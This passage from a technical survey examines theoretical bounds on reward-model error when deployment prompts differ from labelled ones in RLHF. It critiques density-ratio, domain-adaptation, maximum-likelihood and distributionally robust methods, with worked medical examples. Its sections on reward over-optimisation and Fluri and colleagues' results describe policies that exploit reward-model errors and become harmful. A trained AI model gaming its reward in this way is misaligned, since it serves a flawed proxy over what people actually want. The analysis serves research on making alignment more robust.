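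Tang and colleagues measure the training error against the unobserved true reward, which they acknowledge preference labels typically do not reveal. They assume only that this error is bounded, which is already guaranteed for rewards between 0 and 1 because their squared difference is at most 1. The conclusion is informative only if the error is small, and a separate theorem is needed to establish that.

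No theorem about comparisons can supply exactly this quantity, because comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt and the lemma counts that constant as error. The remedy is to apply the change of measure to reward differences instead of rewards. For maximum-likelihood training on independent Bradley-Terry labels, with the true reward in the class, the covering argument already bounds the root-mean-square error in reward differences on new training pairs. If only the prompts change, the average size of the error at deployment is then at most

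$$C_{\mathrm{prompt}}\;c\,(1+e^R)^2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N_\varepsilon/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This is a complete bound for a reward model under prompt shift, but it relies on every assumption behind the covering argument. Since the error falls as $1/\sqrt n$, a prompt factor of 5.025 raises the bound as much as dividing the sample size by about 25. A dataset of 100,000 pairs gives the same bound as about 4,000 pairs collected on deployment prompts, ignoring logarithms.

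Testing the policy on more deployment prompts does not reduce the reward error if the reward model does the scoring. In Tang and colleagues' theorem, 10,000 test prompts with one response each leave a sampling error of at most 0.03 at 95 per cent confidence, when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is negligible. The reward error of up to 0.5025 remains because every test score contains it.

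### A corollary about policies

Liu and colleagues use the largest density ratio. Their main theorem already allows a policy to be judged on prompts from a different distribution than the labelled ones, provided that the algorithm is given the new distribution during training. Corollary 5.8 adds a further shift, to a distribution that the algorithm was not given. If the density ratio between this distribution and the one the algorithm was given is at most $W$, the learned policy's expected true reward on the new prompts falls short of the best policy's by at most order $W/\sqrt n$, with the same hidden factors as in the main theorem.

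The proof writes the shortfall on the new prompts as a weighted average of the shortfall on the old ones, then replaces each weight with $W$. This replacement works only because the comparison is with a policy that is best on every prompt, so the shortfall is never negative. Suppose instead that the learned policy beats some other policy by 0.01 on each non-medical prompt and loses to it by 0.99 on each medical prompt. The average shortfall in training is zero, so the bound would be 50 times zero, or zero, but the shortfall at deployment is 0.49.

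The corollary therefore needs preference data that cover the best policy's responses, whereas the main theorem allows comparison with any policy that the data cover. The corollary also bounds how much reward the policy loses, not the reward model's error. Its bound is loose as well. The main theorem gives about 13 for a linear head with rewards between 0 and 1, and this rises to about 650 under the corollary in the medical example.

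Liu and colleagues prove the corollary for a practical version of their method, which adds an imitation term to DPO and also needs a convexity condition on the reward class. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object that the convexity conditions behind such guarantees do not hold for large language models. They also construct a problem without convexity in which adding the imitation term does not give the guarantee.

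### Does overlap in a plot show coverage?

Liu and colleagues are unusual in checking the density-ratio condition against real prompts. They trained on two preference datasets and tested on two public benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. They used an OpenAI embedding model to convert each prompt into a vector of 1,536 numbers. For each training dataset, they plotted the training and benchmark prompts along the two directions in which the training embeddings varied most. They concluded from the plots that the condition approximately holds.

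The plots are weak evidence for this. When many prompts land on the same point of a plot, the density ratio at that point is an average of those prompts' ratios, so projection can lower the largest ratio but not raise it. A large ratio in the plot would prove that the condition is badly violated, but a small one would not rule out large differences in the other 1,534 dimensions. If medical and other prompts differed only along a direction not shown in the plots, the two sets of points would overlap perfectly even if the true ratio was 50.

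The choice of directions makes this more likely. Suppose two groups of prompts lie a fixed distance apart. Their separation contributes 25 times as much variance when each group contains half of the training prompts as when one group contains only 1 per cent. A method that keeps the directions with the most variance in the training data therefore tends to drop those that distinguish rare topics, whose density ratios may be large.

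Sorting prompts into topics has the same weakness. The prompt factor of 5.025 relied on medical prompts having the same mix in training and at deployment. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of medical prompts concern children in training, but half do at deployment. The ratio is still 50 for medical prompts overall, but it is 2,500 for those about children, and the prompt factor rises to 25. An error bound of 0.5025 becomes 2.5, which is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

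Benchmark size is another limit. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, so a kind of prompt that makes up one in a thousand of the underlying distribution has about a 45 per cent chance of not appearing.

Liu and colleagues also cite their benchmark results in support. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives scores from 1 to 10, one of their models scored 7.38, compared with 7.28 for ordinary DPO and 5.09 before preference training. The other scored 7.92, compared with 7.69 for DPO and 7.27 before preference training. So the benefit of preference training carried over to these prompts. But the corollary concerns how far the trained policy is from the best possible one, which no benchmark measures, and a method can work well on new prompts whether or not their density ratio is bounded.

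### Counting only the errors that the class can make

The density ratio allows for every pattern of error, but a reward model from a restricted class can make only some of them. A coverage coefficient can account for this restriction. To define theirs, Liu and colleagues take each function's average error in reward differences over pairs of one response from the comparison policy and one from a fixed baseline policy, then divide it by the function's root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over the reward class.

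The density ratio bounds this coefficient from above, but the coefficient can be finite even when the ratio is infinite. Suppose people value only how well a response supports its claims, and every reward function in the class is an unknown weight times a known measure of support. The training data contain no medical prompts, so the density ratio is infinite. The two responses in a training pair have a root-mean-square difference in support of 0.5, and on medical prompts the policy's response scores 0.8 higher on support than the baseline's. An error in the weight therefore produces an error on medical prompts that is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times the root-mean-square training error, so the coefficient is 1.6. If the training error is 0.1, the average error on medical prompts is at most 0.16.

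A small coefficient is useful only if the true reward belongs to the restricted class, which is a strong assumption. Enlarging the class can raise the coefficient. If the class also has a weight for whether a response states a dose, and doses never occur in the training pairs, the data do not constrain that weight and the coefficient is infinite again. If 1 per cent of training prompts are medical, a network flexible enough to err on medical prompts separately could bring the coefficient back up to 5.025.

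The idea also appears in reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, where *OPRIDE* (2026) uses a coefficient that Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021. The coefficient applies to a class of value functions, which predict long-run value. It is the largest ratio, over the class, of a function's squared Bellman error under one distribution to its squared Bellman error under another. A Bellman error is the difference between the value predicted now and the reward plus the value predicted one step later. Because the coefficient concerns value functions, it does not directly bound the error of a learned reward.

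### Why trained policies find the errors

Users do not usually choose their prompts to exploit a reward model, so its errors need not fall where the density ratio is high. But RLHF trains the policy to raise the learned reward, which is the true reward plus the error, so it favours whichever of two equally good responses the reward model overrates.

This happens even when the errors are pure noise. Suppose a policy can choose among 100 responses with the same true reward, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The expected error is about 0.25 for the highest-scoring response, compared with zero for a response picked at random.

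In the medical example, suppose the reference policy gives 1 per cent of its medical answers in a very confident tone, and the reward model scores those answers too high by 1 and all others correctly. Only one training response in 10,000 has an error, so the root-mean-square training error is 0.01. If RLHF makes the policy answer every medical prompt in that tone and its other answers don't change, the response factor is 10. The bound of Tang and colleagues is $5.025\times10\times0.01=0.5025$, and the actual average error is 0.5. The deployment error is as large as before, although the training error is ten times smaller.

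The result can be reward over-optimisation, in which the policy's learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. Huang and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary overfitting because the preference data do not cover every alternative response, so the learner cannot directly evaluate what would happen if the policy changed.

More data may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's responses. If the reward model class does not contain the true reward, training finds the best approximation for those responses, which may not be the best for a later policy's responses. For example, people might prefer longer answers up to one page and shorter ones after that. A reward that is linear in length and fitted to answers under a page would increase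 with length, no matter how many of those answers were compared, and RLHF would push the policy well past one page.

### Low training error with high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), summarising a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, ask when a small training error guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. A reward model's error is its absolute difference from the true reward, divided by the true reward's range. They call a training distribution safe, for an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ and regret limit $L$, if every policy that is optimal for a reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ has regret below $L$.

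They first prove that if the training distribution gives every possible prompt and response some probability, then for any positive regret limit $L$, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes the distribution safe. Their proof covers $\varepsilon$ up to $L/\sqrt2$ times the probability of the least likely prompt and response, and they show that this condition is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$. With about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 word pieces each, the permitted error is below $10^{-470}$.

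For a fixed tolerance, a training distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and all the responses it gives have a total training probability below $\varepsilon$. The proof constructs a reward model that gives those responses very high scores and agrees with the true reward everywhere else. Its average error stays within the tolerance because the responses are rare in training, yet the bad policy is optimal for it. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that learns to refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, such as one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will hardly appear in the training data.

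A better training distribution may not exist. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and there are 100 high-regret policies, none of which shares a response with another. The training probabilities of all their responses add up to at most 1, so at least one policy's responses have a total probability of 0.01 or less. Adding examples of one harmful style lowers the probability of other responses. Fluri and colleagues use this argument to prove that every training distribution is unsafe in such a case. For policies trained without a penalty, they also prove that a training distribution is safe exactly when its probabilities satisfy a set of linear inequalities, but the coefficients depend on the unknown true reward.

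These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model within the tolerance exists, but not how likely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues say that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They suggest that their theorems might explain jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), but they do not test whether real jailbreaks arise this way.

### What a penalty changes

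RLHF normally penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, a small enough reward error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy. The guarantee requires that the training distribution covers every prompt and response, and that the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward.

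A weaker form of the negative result also holds with a penalty. For a regret limit below 1, the distribution is unsafe if the responses of some worst possible policy have a training probability of at most $\varepsilon/(1+K)$, where $K$ depends on the penalty, the regret limit and the problem. With the penalty, the reward model has to overrate the bad responses by more, so they must be rarer to keep the average error within the tolerance.

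A separate theorem covers RLHF with the usual penalty, a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It applies if the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability and each prompt has at least one bad response to which the policy gives a sufficiently low probability. The training distribution is then unsafe whichever prompts the developer chooses to label. Choosing prompts that match deployment would remove the prompt factor but not protect against errors on rare responses.

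A calculation for a single prompt shows why the usual penalty is so weak. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response one time in a million, its true reward is 1 below that of every other response, and $\beta=0.1$. The penalised optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the harmful response gets half of the probability if the reward model scores it $0.1\times\ln(10^6)\approx1.4$ above the others. This requires an error of 2.4 on the harmful response, which adds only $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to the average training error because the response is so rare. If the response were a million times rarer, the required error would rise only to 3.8, and its contribution to the average would fall to about $3.8\times10^{-12}$.

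Huang and colleagues propose adding a chi-squared divergence penalty, which penalises the mean density ratio between the trained and the reference policy. When the response factor is the same for every prompt, this mean equals its square. With this penalty at $\beta=0.1$, the harmful response would need a score about 50,000 above the others to get half of the probability. An error that large would add 0.05 to the average training error, and this contribution would be the same however rare the response is. Errors large enough to mislead the policy on a prompt therefore show up in that prompt's average error.

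Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far their method's policy falls short of a comparison policy. The bound depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, rather than every policy training might produce. It does not contradict the negative theorems, because it compares the trained policy with policies that the data cover, whereas regret compares it with the best possible policy.

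They tested the method against DPO on summarising posts. With $\beta=0.05$ and one pass through the data, their method had a win rate of 56.5 per cent and DPO 55.8 per cent. With $\beta=0.005$ and four passes, where over-optimisation is a greater risk, the rates were 51.6 per cent for their method and 0.5 per cent for DPO. They describe this single-task evaluation as preliminary, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

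Their theorem assumes that prompts for labelling and deployment come from the same distribution, so it does not cover prompt shift. If the reward model overrates a harmful response in this way only on medical prompts, which make up 1 per cent of the training data, the contribution of 0.05 on those prompts raises the average training error by only 0.0005, but a quarter of all responses at deployment are harmful.

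## Assumptions that replace a bounded density ratio

If none of the labelled prompts are medical, the density ratio for medical prompts is infinite and a change of measure gives no guarantee for them. A reward model may still rank medical answers well, for instance because people want the same things from medical answers as from answers about code. Proving that it does requires an assumption that links the medical prompts to the labelled ones in some other way. The assumptions below apply when only the prompts change, and responses to a given prompt come from the same source in training and at deployment.

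### One good model for both sets of prompts

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound for classifiers that contains no density ratio. For the ranking error of a reward model $r$ from a class $H$, it becomes

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(r)\le \mathrm{err}_P(r)+\tfrac12 d_H(P,Q)+\lambda.$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ that any single $h$ in $H$ achieves, so it is small if one reward model does well on both sets of prompts. The divergence $d_H$ depends on how often two members of $H$ order a pair of responses differently. It is twice the largest difference between this rate under $P$ and under $Q$, over all choices of the two members.

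The proof compares $r$ with the $h$ that has the smallest joint error. If $r$ misranks a deployment pair, then either $h$ misranks it too or $r$ and $h$ disagree on it. The probability that they disagree is at most $\tfrac12 d_H$ higher at deployment than in training. In training they disagree only on pairs that one of them misranks, which happens with probability at most $\mathrm{err}_P(r)+\mathrm{err}_P(h)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

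Label noise counts twice in $\lambda$, which adds the errors on training and deployment prompts. On pairs whose true rewards differ by 1, even the true reward function disagrees with 27 per cent of the labels, so the joint error is 0.54. The bound is then useless for ranking, since random guessing has an error of 0.5. Counting errors against the true order of the responses again solves this, because realisability then makes $\lambda$ zero, but the training error can no longer be measured directly from noisy labels.

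The divergence is large for any class that can distinguish the two sets of prompts. In the medical example, where medical prompts go from 1 per cent to half, suppose $H$ contains two reward functions that agree on every coding prompt and disagree on every medical one. This is realistic for large networks, which can easily recognise medical prompts and score them separately. The two functions disagree on 1 per cent of pairs in training and 50 per cent at deployment, so half the divergence is at least 0.49. The bound is then below 0.5 only if the training error and the joint error add up to less than 0.01. If all deployment prompts are medical and no training prompts are, half the divergence is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

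By contrast, suppose each reward function in the class is a positive or negative weight times how well a response supports its claims. Any two members then agree on every pair or disagree on every pair, so the divergence is zero whatever the prompts. The deployment error is at most the training error plus $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is small only if people's preferences depend largely on this support in both sets of prompts. Enlarging the class can reduce $\lambda$, but it can also increase the divergence.

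### Why unlabelled prompts are not enough

The divergence depends only on disagreements between reward functions, so a developer can in principle estimate it from unlabelled prompts and responses. The developer can't estimate the joint error this way, because it contains $\mathrm{err}_Q$, which depends on labels that nobody has collected.

Suppose all training prompts are about coding, all deployment prompts are medical, and people always prefer the better-supported answer to a coding question. On medical questions, they might also always prefer the better-supported answer, or always prefer the other one because it is easier to read. Both cases count as prompt shift, because the true reward is a fixed function of prompt and response in each. The training labels and the unlabelled medical prompts are identical in both cases. A reward model that orders a medical pair correctly in one case orders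 it wrongly in the other, so it misranks at least half of the medical pairs in at least one case.

If the reward model has a single weight on support, the divergence is 0 in both cases, but the joint error is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If it has a separate weight for each kind of prompt, some reward function fits every label in either case, so the joint error is 0, but half the divergence is 1. A small value of one term therefore does not guarantee a low error at deployment if the other term is large.

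*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves this more generally, for any algorithm that has labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data. Even if the labelling rule stays the same, neither a small divergence nor a shared good model is enough on its own to ensure success. The theorems imply that confidence in a reward model on new prompts has to come partly from outside these data, for example from knowledge of what patients want. They are about worst cases and don't imply that real medical preferences reverse.

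### Aligning the features of a reward model

A developer can also try to reduce the divergence during training. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, which uses labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from a target domain. DIAL adds two outputs to a language model, a reward head and a critic. The critic learns to give source and target examples different scores, with a penalty that keeps its scores from changing too fast. The gap between its average scores for the two domains estimates the Wasserstein distance between their features, which is the smallest average distance the features of one set must move to match the other. The language model learns to reduce this gap while the reward head fits the source preferences.

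Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on Gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion weights. For each task, the table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on source labels and one trained on target labels. The figures are averages over the versions of each task.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, accuracy | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
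| Formal to informal Reddit posts, accuracy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset, accuracy | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of arguments to full essays, rank correlation | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

In the translation task, DIAL did as well on average as training on labelled translations. Translation changes the wording but mostly keeps the reasons for preferring an answer, so one reward model can probably do well on both the original and translated data. In the essay task, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap to training on target labels. A simpler method, which added a text-generation loss on the source data and used no essays, did equally well. The safety examples came from the same distribution as the full dataset, so that task tests learning from few labels more than prompt shift.

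Wu and Choudhury also prove a bound. They measure error by $\sigma(r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+))$, the probability that a Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$ gives to the wrong choice. If the reward changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between inputs, the theorem states that

$$\text{target error}\le\text{source error}+\tfrac K2\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between source and target inputs. This bound has no joint-error term, although the impossibility results show that some such term is necessary.

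A small example contradicts the theorem. Suppose the only source prompt asks about the dose for an adult and the only target prompt asks about the dose for a child. The prompts are 0.1 apart, and both come with the same two responses, which are 1 apart. People prefer the first response for the adult and the second for the child. A reward model with $K=2$ can score the first response 2 higher on both prompts. Its source error is 0.12 and the theorem allows a target error of at most 0.22, but the actual target error is 0.88. The proof treats the expected error at an input as the same smooth function in both domains, but that error depends on which response people prefer, and this can reverse between two similar prompts.

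The theorem would need a further condition that true preferences also vary smoothly, and aligning the features can make that condition false. If training gives adult and child prompts the same features, their Wasserstein distance is zero, and no reward head can rank responses correctly for both where their true preferences differ. Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure in an odd-one-out task. If the source lists contain four fruits and a vegetable, and the target lists contain four vegetables and a fruit, the network could align the features and learn the rule "not fruit", which is right on every source list and wrong on every target list. A developer can measure source error and feature distance, but neither would reveal the mistake.

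### When ordinary training is already optimal

Realisability is another assumption that can link training to deployment. If the training pairs also determine all the weights, a reward model that learns the right weights from coding prompts is also right on medical prompts. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) derives how fast the deployment error shrinks under these conditions. Prompt shift is a form of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule for the labels does not.

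Their bound depends on the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much one example reveals about the weights. For a linear Bradley-Terry reward, it is the average of $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$, where $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $p$ the probability that people prefer the first. Let $I_P$ be this matrix for training pairs and $I_Q$ for deployment pairs. With enough data and probability at least $1-2\delta$, the log-loss of the maximum-likelihood model at deployment exceeds that of the true reward by at most

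$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_Q I_P^{-1})\,\ln(d/\delta)}{n},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $c$ a constant. The inverse of $I_P$ describes how uncertain the weights are after training, and $I_Q$ describes how much errors in them cost at deployment. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other algorithm has a better worst-case rate, apart from constants and the logarithm.

Suppose every pair contains a longer and a shorter answer. People prefer the longer one on coding prompts and the shorter one on medical prompts, with log-odds of 1 in both cases. A reward model with a separate weight on length for each kind of prompt can represent these preferences exactly. The information about each weight in $I_Q$ is its value in $I_P$ multiplied by the density ratio of the corresponding prompts, which is 50 for medical prompts and about 0.505 for coding prompts. The trace is the sum of these ratios,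 50.5. By classical large-sample theory, the leading term of the average excess log-loss is the trace divided by $2n$, which is about 0.00025 for 100,000 pairs.

Nearly all of this excess comes from the medical weight, which the model learns from only 1,000 pairs. The excess on medical prompts is $1/(2\times1{,}000)=0.0005$, and half the deployment prompts are medical. Without the shift, the total excess would be 0.00001.

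Now suppose people prefer longer answers equally strongly on both kinds of prompt, and the class has a single coefficient for length. Ordinary training then has an excess of $1/(2n)$, as if there were no shift. If the developer multiplies each pair's loss by the prompt's density ratio, the excess rises to $25.25/(2n)$, because the 1,000 medical pairs now provide half of the total weight and the other 99,000 share the rest. The weighting loses as much information as discarding 96 per cent of the dataset.

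The trace can be finite even when the density ratio is infinite. In a logistic regression example, Ge and colleagues draw training inputs from the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions and deployment inputs from the same sphere shifted by a distance $v$. The two surfaces barely intersect, so the density ratio is infinite almost everywhere at deployment. The trace is still of order $d+v^2$, because the same weights apply to every input.

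The theorem holds only with enough data, and in the sphere example the required number of pairs grows at least as fast as $d^4$. For a linear head with 4,096 weights, this is about $3\times10^{14}$ pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms, though Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may not be tight. The theorem also requires $I_P$ to be invertible. Like Chen and colleagues' condition on $\alpha$, this rules out a transformer whose weights are all trained, because some changes to the weights leave every reward the same. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to make realisability approximately true, but their other conditions fail for these models.

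### What happens when the class leaves out the truth

In the earlier example, people prefer longer answers about code and shorter medical answers. If the reward model has only one weight for length, training on 99 per cent coding prompts makes it favour longer answers, with log-odds that approach 0.98 as data accumulate. At deployment, where half the prompts are medical, its log-loss is 0.81, compared with 0.58 for the true reward. This excess of 0.23 is about 900 times the excess of 0.00025 for the two-weight model trained on 100,000 pairs, and adding more pairs does not remove it.

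On the training distribution, the missing weight raises the log-loss by only 0.005, so a developer could easily overlook it. A developer who suspects that length matters differently in medicine can add a second weight and check whether held-out log-loss improves. This test finds only omissions someone thinks to look for, and it cannot find this one if the dataset contains no medical prompts.

Weighting the training examples by the density ratio makes training converge to a length weight of zero, the best single value for deployment, and lowers the log-loss from 0.81 to 0.69. The remaining excess of 0.11 is due to the limits of the model class. Ge and colleagues prove that the weighted method approaches the best model in the class when the truth lies outside it, but their theorem requires a bounded density ratio.

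Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that the problem extends beyond models with few parameters to kernel ridge regression, which can fit very flexible functions. When the model class leaves out the true function, unweighted training converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which may be a poor one for the test inputs. They suggest that very large models suffer less because they can approximate more functions. Their theory covers regression with squared error, and nobody has carried it over to preference labels on a fully trained network.

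### Limiting the size of the shift

A developer may be unsure whether the model class contains the true reward function but willing to assume that deployment is not too different from training. The developer can then use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which selects the model with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within a given distance of the training distribution.

For the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of $(w-1)^2$ over training prompts, the worst case has a simple form. Let $\ell$ be the loss on a prompt, $\mu$ its training average and $w$ the density ratio. Since $w-1$ averages to zero in training,

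$$\mathbb E_Q[\ell]-\mu=\mathbb E_P[(w-1)(\ell-\mu)]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_P[(w-1)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

If the chi-squared divergence is at most $\rho$, called the radius, the deployment loss is therefore at most

$$\mu+\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}.$$

A distribution reaches this bound if its density ratio increases linearly with the loss. Such a distribution exists as long as that linear function is never negative.

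In the medical example, the mean square of the density ratio is 25.25, so the radius must be at least 24.25. The earlier reward model has an error rate of 60 per cent on every medical prompt and 10 per cent on every other prompt, so its average training error is 0.105 and the variance in error rate between prompts is 0.002475. The formula gives $0.105+\sqrt{24.25\times0.002475}=0.35$, which is exactly the deployment error.

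The bound is tight because only the distribution of prompts may vary. If the distribution of whole preference pairs may vary, labels included, the loss is 0 or 1 for each pair, its variance is 0.094, and the formula gives a bound of 1.6. A radius of 8.5 is already enough to put all the probability on misranked pairs, which makes the worst-case error 1. To get the tighter bound, a developer has to separate differences between prompts from noise within each prompt, for example by collecting two independently drawn and labelled pairs per prompt.

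The right radius depends on what users will ask, so it cannot be determined from preference data. Comparing prompts by broad topic can underestimate both the radius and the density ratio.

### Training reward models for the worst case

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply DRO to reward models, to the policies trained on them and to DPO. Their goal is robustness to new prompts, but for reward models they let the distribution of whole preference pairs vary. They mainly measure the shift by total variation distance, the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is 0.49 for the medical shift. Moving that much probability from the other prompts to medical ones gives an error of 0.35, but moving it from correctly ranked pairs to misranked ones gives 0.595, which is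 worse than random guessing.

For each small batch of training pairs, the algorithm finds the weights within the allowed distance that maximise the loss, then takes a gradient step with them. With 100 pairs and a radius of 0.2, the pair with the highest loss gets a weight of 0.21 instead of 0.01. That pair may come from a neglected topic, or a labeller may have clicked on the wrong answer.

For linear rewards, Mandal and colleagues state that the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest worst-case loss after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, each using a batch of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ would therefore take about 16 times as many pairs in total.

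However, the proof contains an error. It bounds the root-mean-square density ratio above by the mean density ratio, but the root mean square is always at least as large as the mean. Suppose the loss is 1 on one pair in a million and 0 on the rest. With a radius of 0.2, the worst distribution puts a probability of 0.2 on the rare pairs, so the worst-case loss is 0.2. A batch of 10,000 pairs has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of them, and no weighting can emphasise pairs that are missing from the batch, so the average worst-case loss within batches is only 0.002. The gap between these two losses is 0.198, but the lemma behind the theorem allows at most 0.153. A chi-squared ball avoids this step because it limits the mean-square density ratio directly.

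Mandal and colleagues started from a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, trained reward models on 400,000 examples, and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark of preference pairs. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Radius | All categories | Reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 66.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 |
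| 0.6 | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 |

The best radius improved the overall average by 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on reasoning but fell from 45.0 to 42.5 per cent on difficult chat pairs. The medical shift would need a radius of 0.49, and reward models trained at the nearest radii tested, 0.4 and 0.6, did much worse than those trained the ordinary way.

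The robust version of DPO handled large radii better. Accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 61.1 to 64.4 per cent at a radius of 0.4. Accuracy on test data from the training distribution also rose, from 60.9 to 64.5 per cent at a radius of 1, so protection against shift cannot fully explain the gains. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why robust training helps with reasoning.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) develops two other robust versions of DPO. One limits the shift in Wasserstein distance, the other in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Prompts, responses and labels may all vary, so the methods also aim to protect against changes in people's preferences. A Wasserstein limit can allow prompts that never occurred in training if they are close to some that did.

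For policies that are linear in known features, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimated weights approach the robust optimum at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs, rather than 4 times as many. They leave open whether a better proof could close the gap. The result is about policies, so it does not bound the error of a separate reward model.

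Their theorem also requires that every weight can be learned from the pairs under every distribution within the allowed distance. The medical shift has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 1.61 nats, and a ball of that radius contains the training distribution restricted to any fifth of the training pairs. Suppose that in 20 per cent of pairs, both responses cite sources or neither does. The ball then contains a distribution in which citations never differ within a pair, so the weight on citations cannot be learned and the condition fails. Even if citations differ in 99 per cent of pairs, the condition fails once the radius exceeds about 4.6 nats.

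Xu and colleagues' experiments mostly change the preferences rather than the prompts. In one, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences that mainly rewarded expressions of fear and evaluated it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. Ordinary DPO got much worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed fairly stable.

In another experiment, they trained Llama models on one set of prompts and tested them on six standard benchmarks. For the model with 8 billion weights, the Kullback-Leibler version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to as much as 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to as much as 0.24, but the multi-step reasoning score fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower.

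## Using prompts and labels from deployment

Robust training requires a developer to guess how far deployment prompts will differ from the labelled ones. Once users have sent some prompts, the developer can estimate the difference instead. The developer can use these prompts to reweight the existing preference pairs without collecting new labels, provided that people would judge a given pair the same way in training and at deployment.

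### Estimating density ratios

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a common way to estimate the density ratio between deployment and training prompts. The developer mixes prompts from both sources and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives prompt $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from deployment, the odds $c(x)/(1-c(x))$ are proportional to the density ratio. The exact probabilities may be available when a program generates the data, but nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular prompt. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) notes that weighting uses classifier odds when the exact probabilities are unavailable.

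In the medical example, with equal numbers of training and deployment prompts, an accurate classifier gives a medical prompt a probability of about 0.98, or odds of 50. If the classifier gives 0.99 instead, the weight becomes 99, so a small error in the probability nearly doubles the weight. In an experiment by Tibshirani and colleagues, one type of classifier sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99.

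The classifier may also pick up differences unrelated to preferences. If deployment prompts mention a product released after the labelling, the classifier can use the product's name to recognise them. The weights then become more uneven without correcting any error.

### What weighting costs

Let $X_i$ be 1 if a fixed reward model $r$ misranks training pair $i$ and 0 otherwise. The importance-weighted estimate of its deployment error is

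$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_w(r)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)X_i.$$

If the weights are correct, the change of measure makes the average value of this estimate equal to $\mathrm{err}_Q(r)$. For independent pairs, its variance is

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb E_P[w^2X]-\mathrm{err}_Q(r)^2\Big).$$

For the reward model that misranks 60 per cent of medical pairs and 10 per cent of others, the variance is $14.9/n$. If the $n$ labelled pairs came from deployment, it would be $0.23/n$. For 100,000 pairs, the standard deviations are 0.012 and 0.0015 respectively.

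Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ halves the variance in this example. If errors vary equally around the overall error rate on all kinds of prompt, the resulting estimate is about as precise as one from

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathbb E_P[w^2]}=\frac{n}{1+\chi^2}$$

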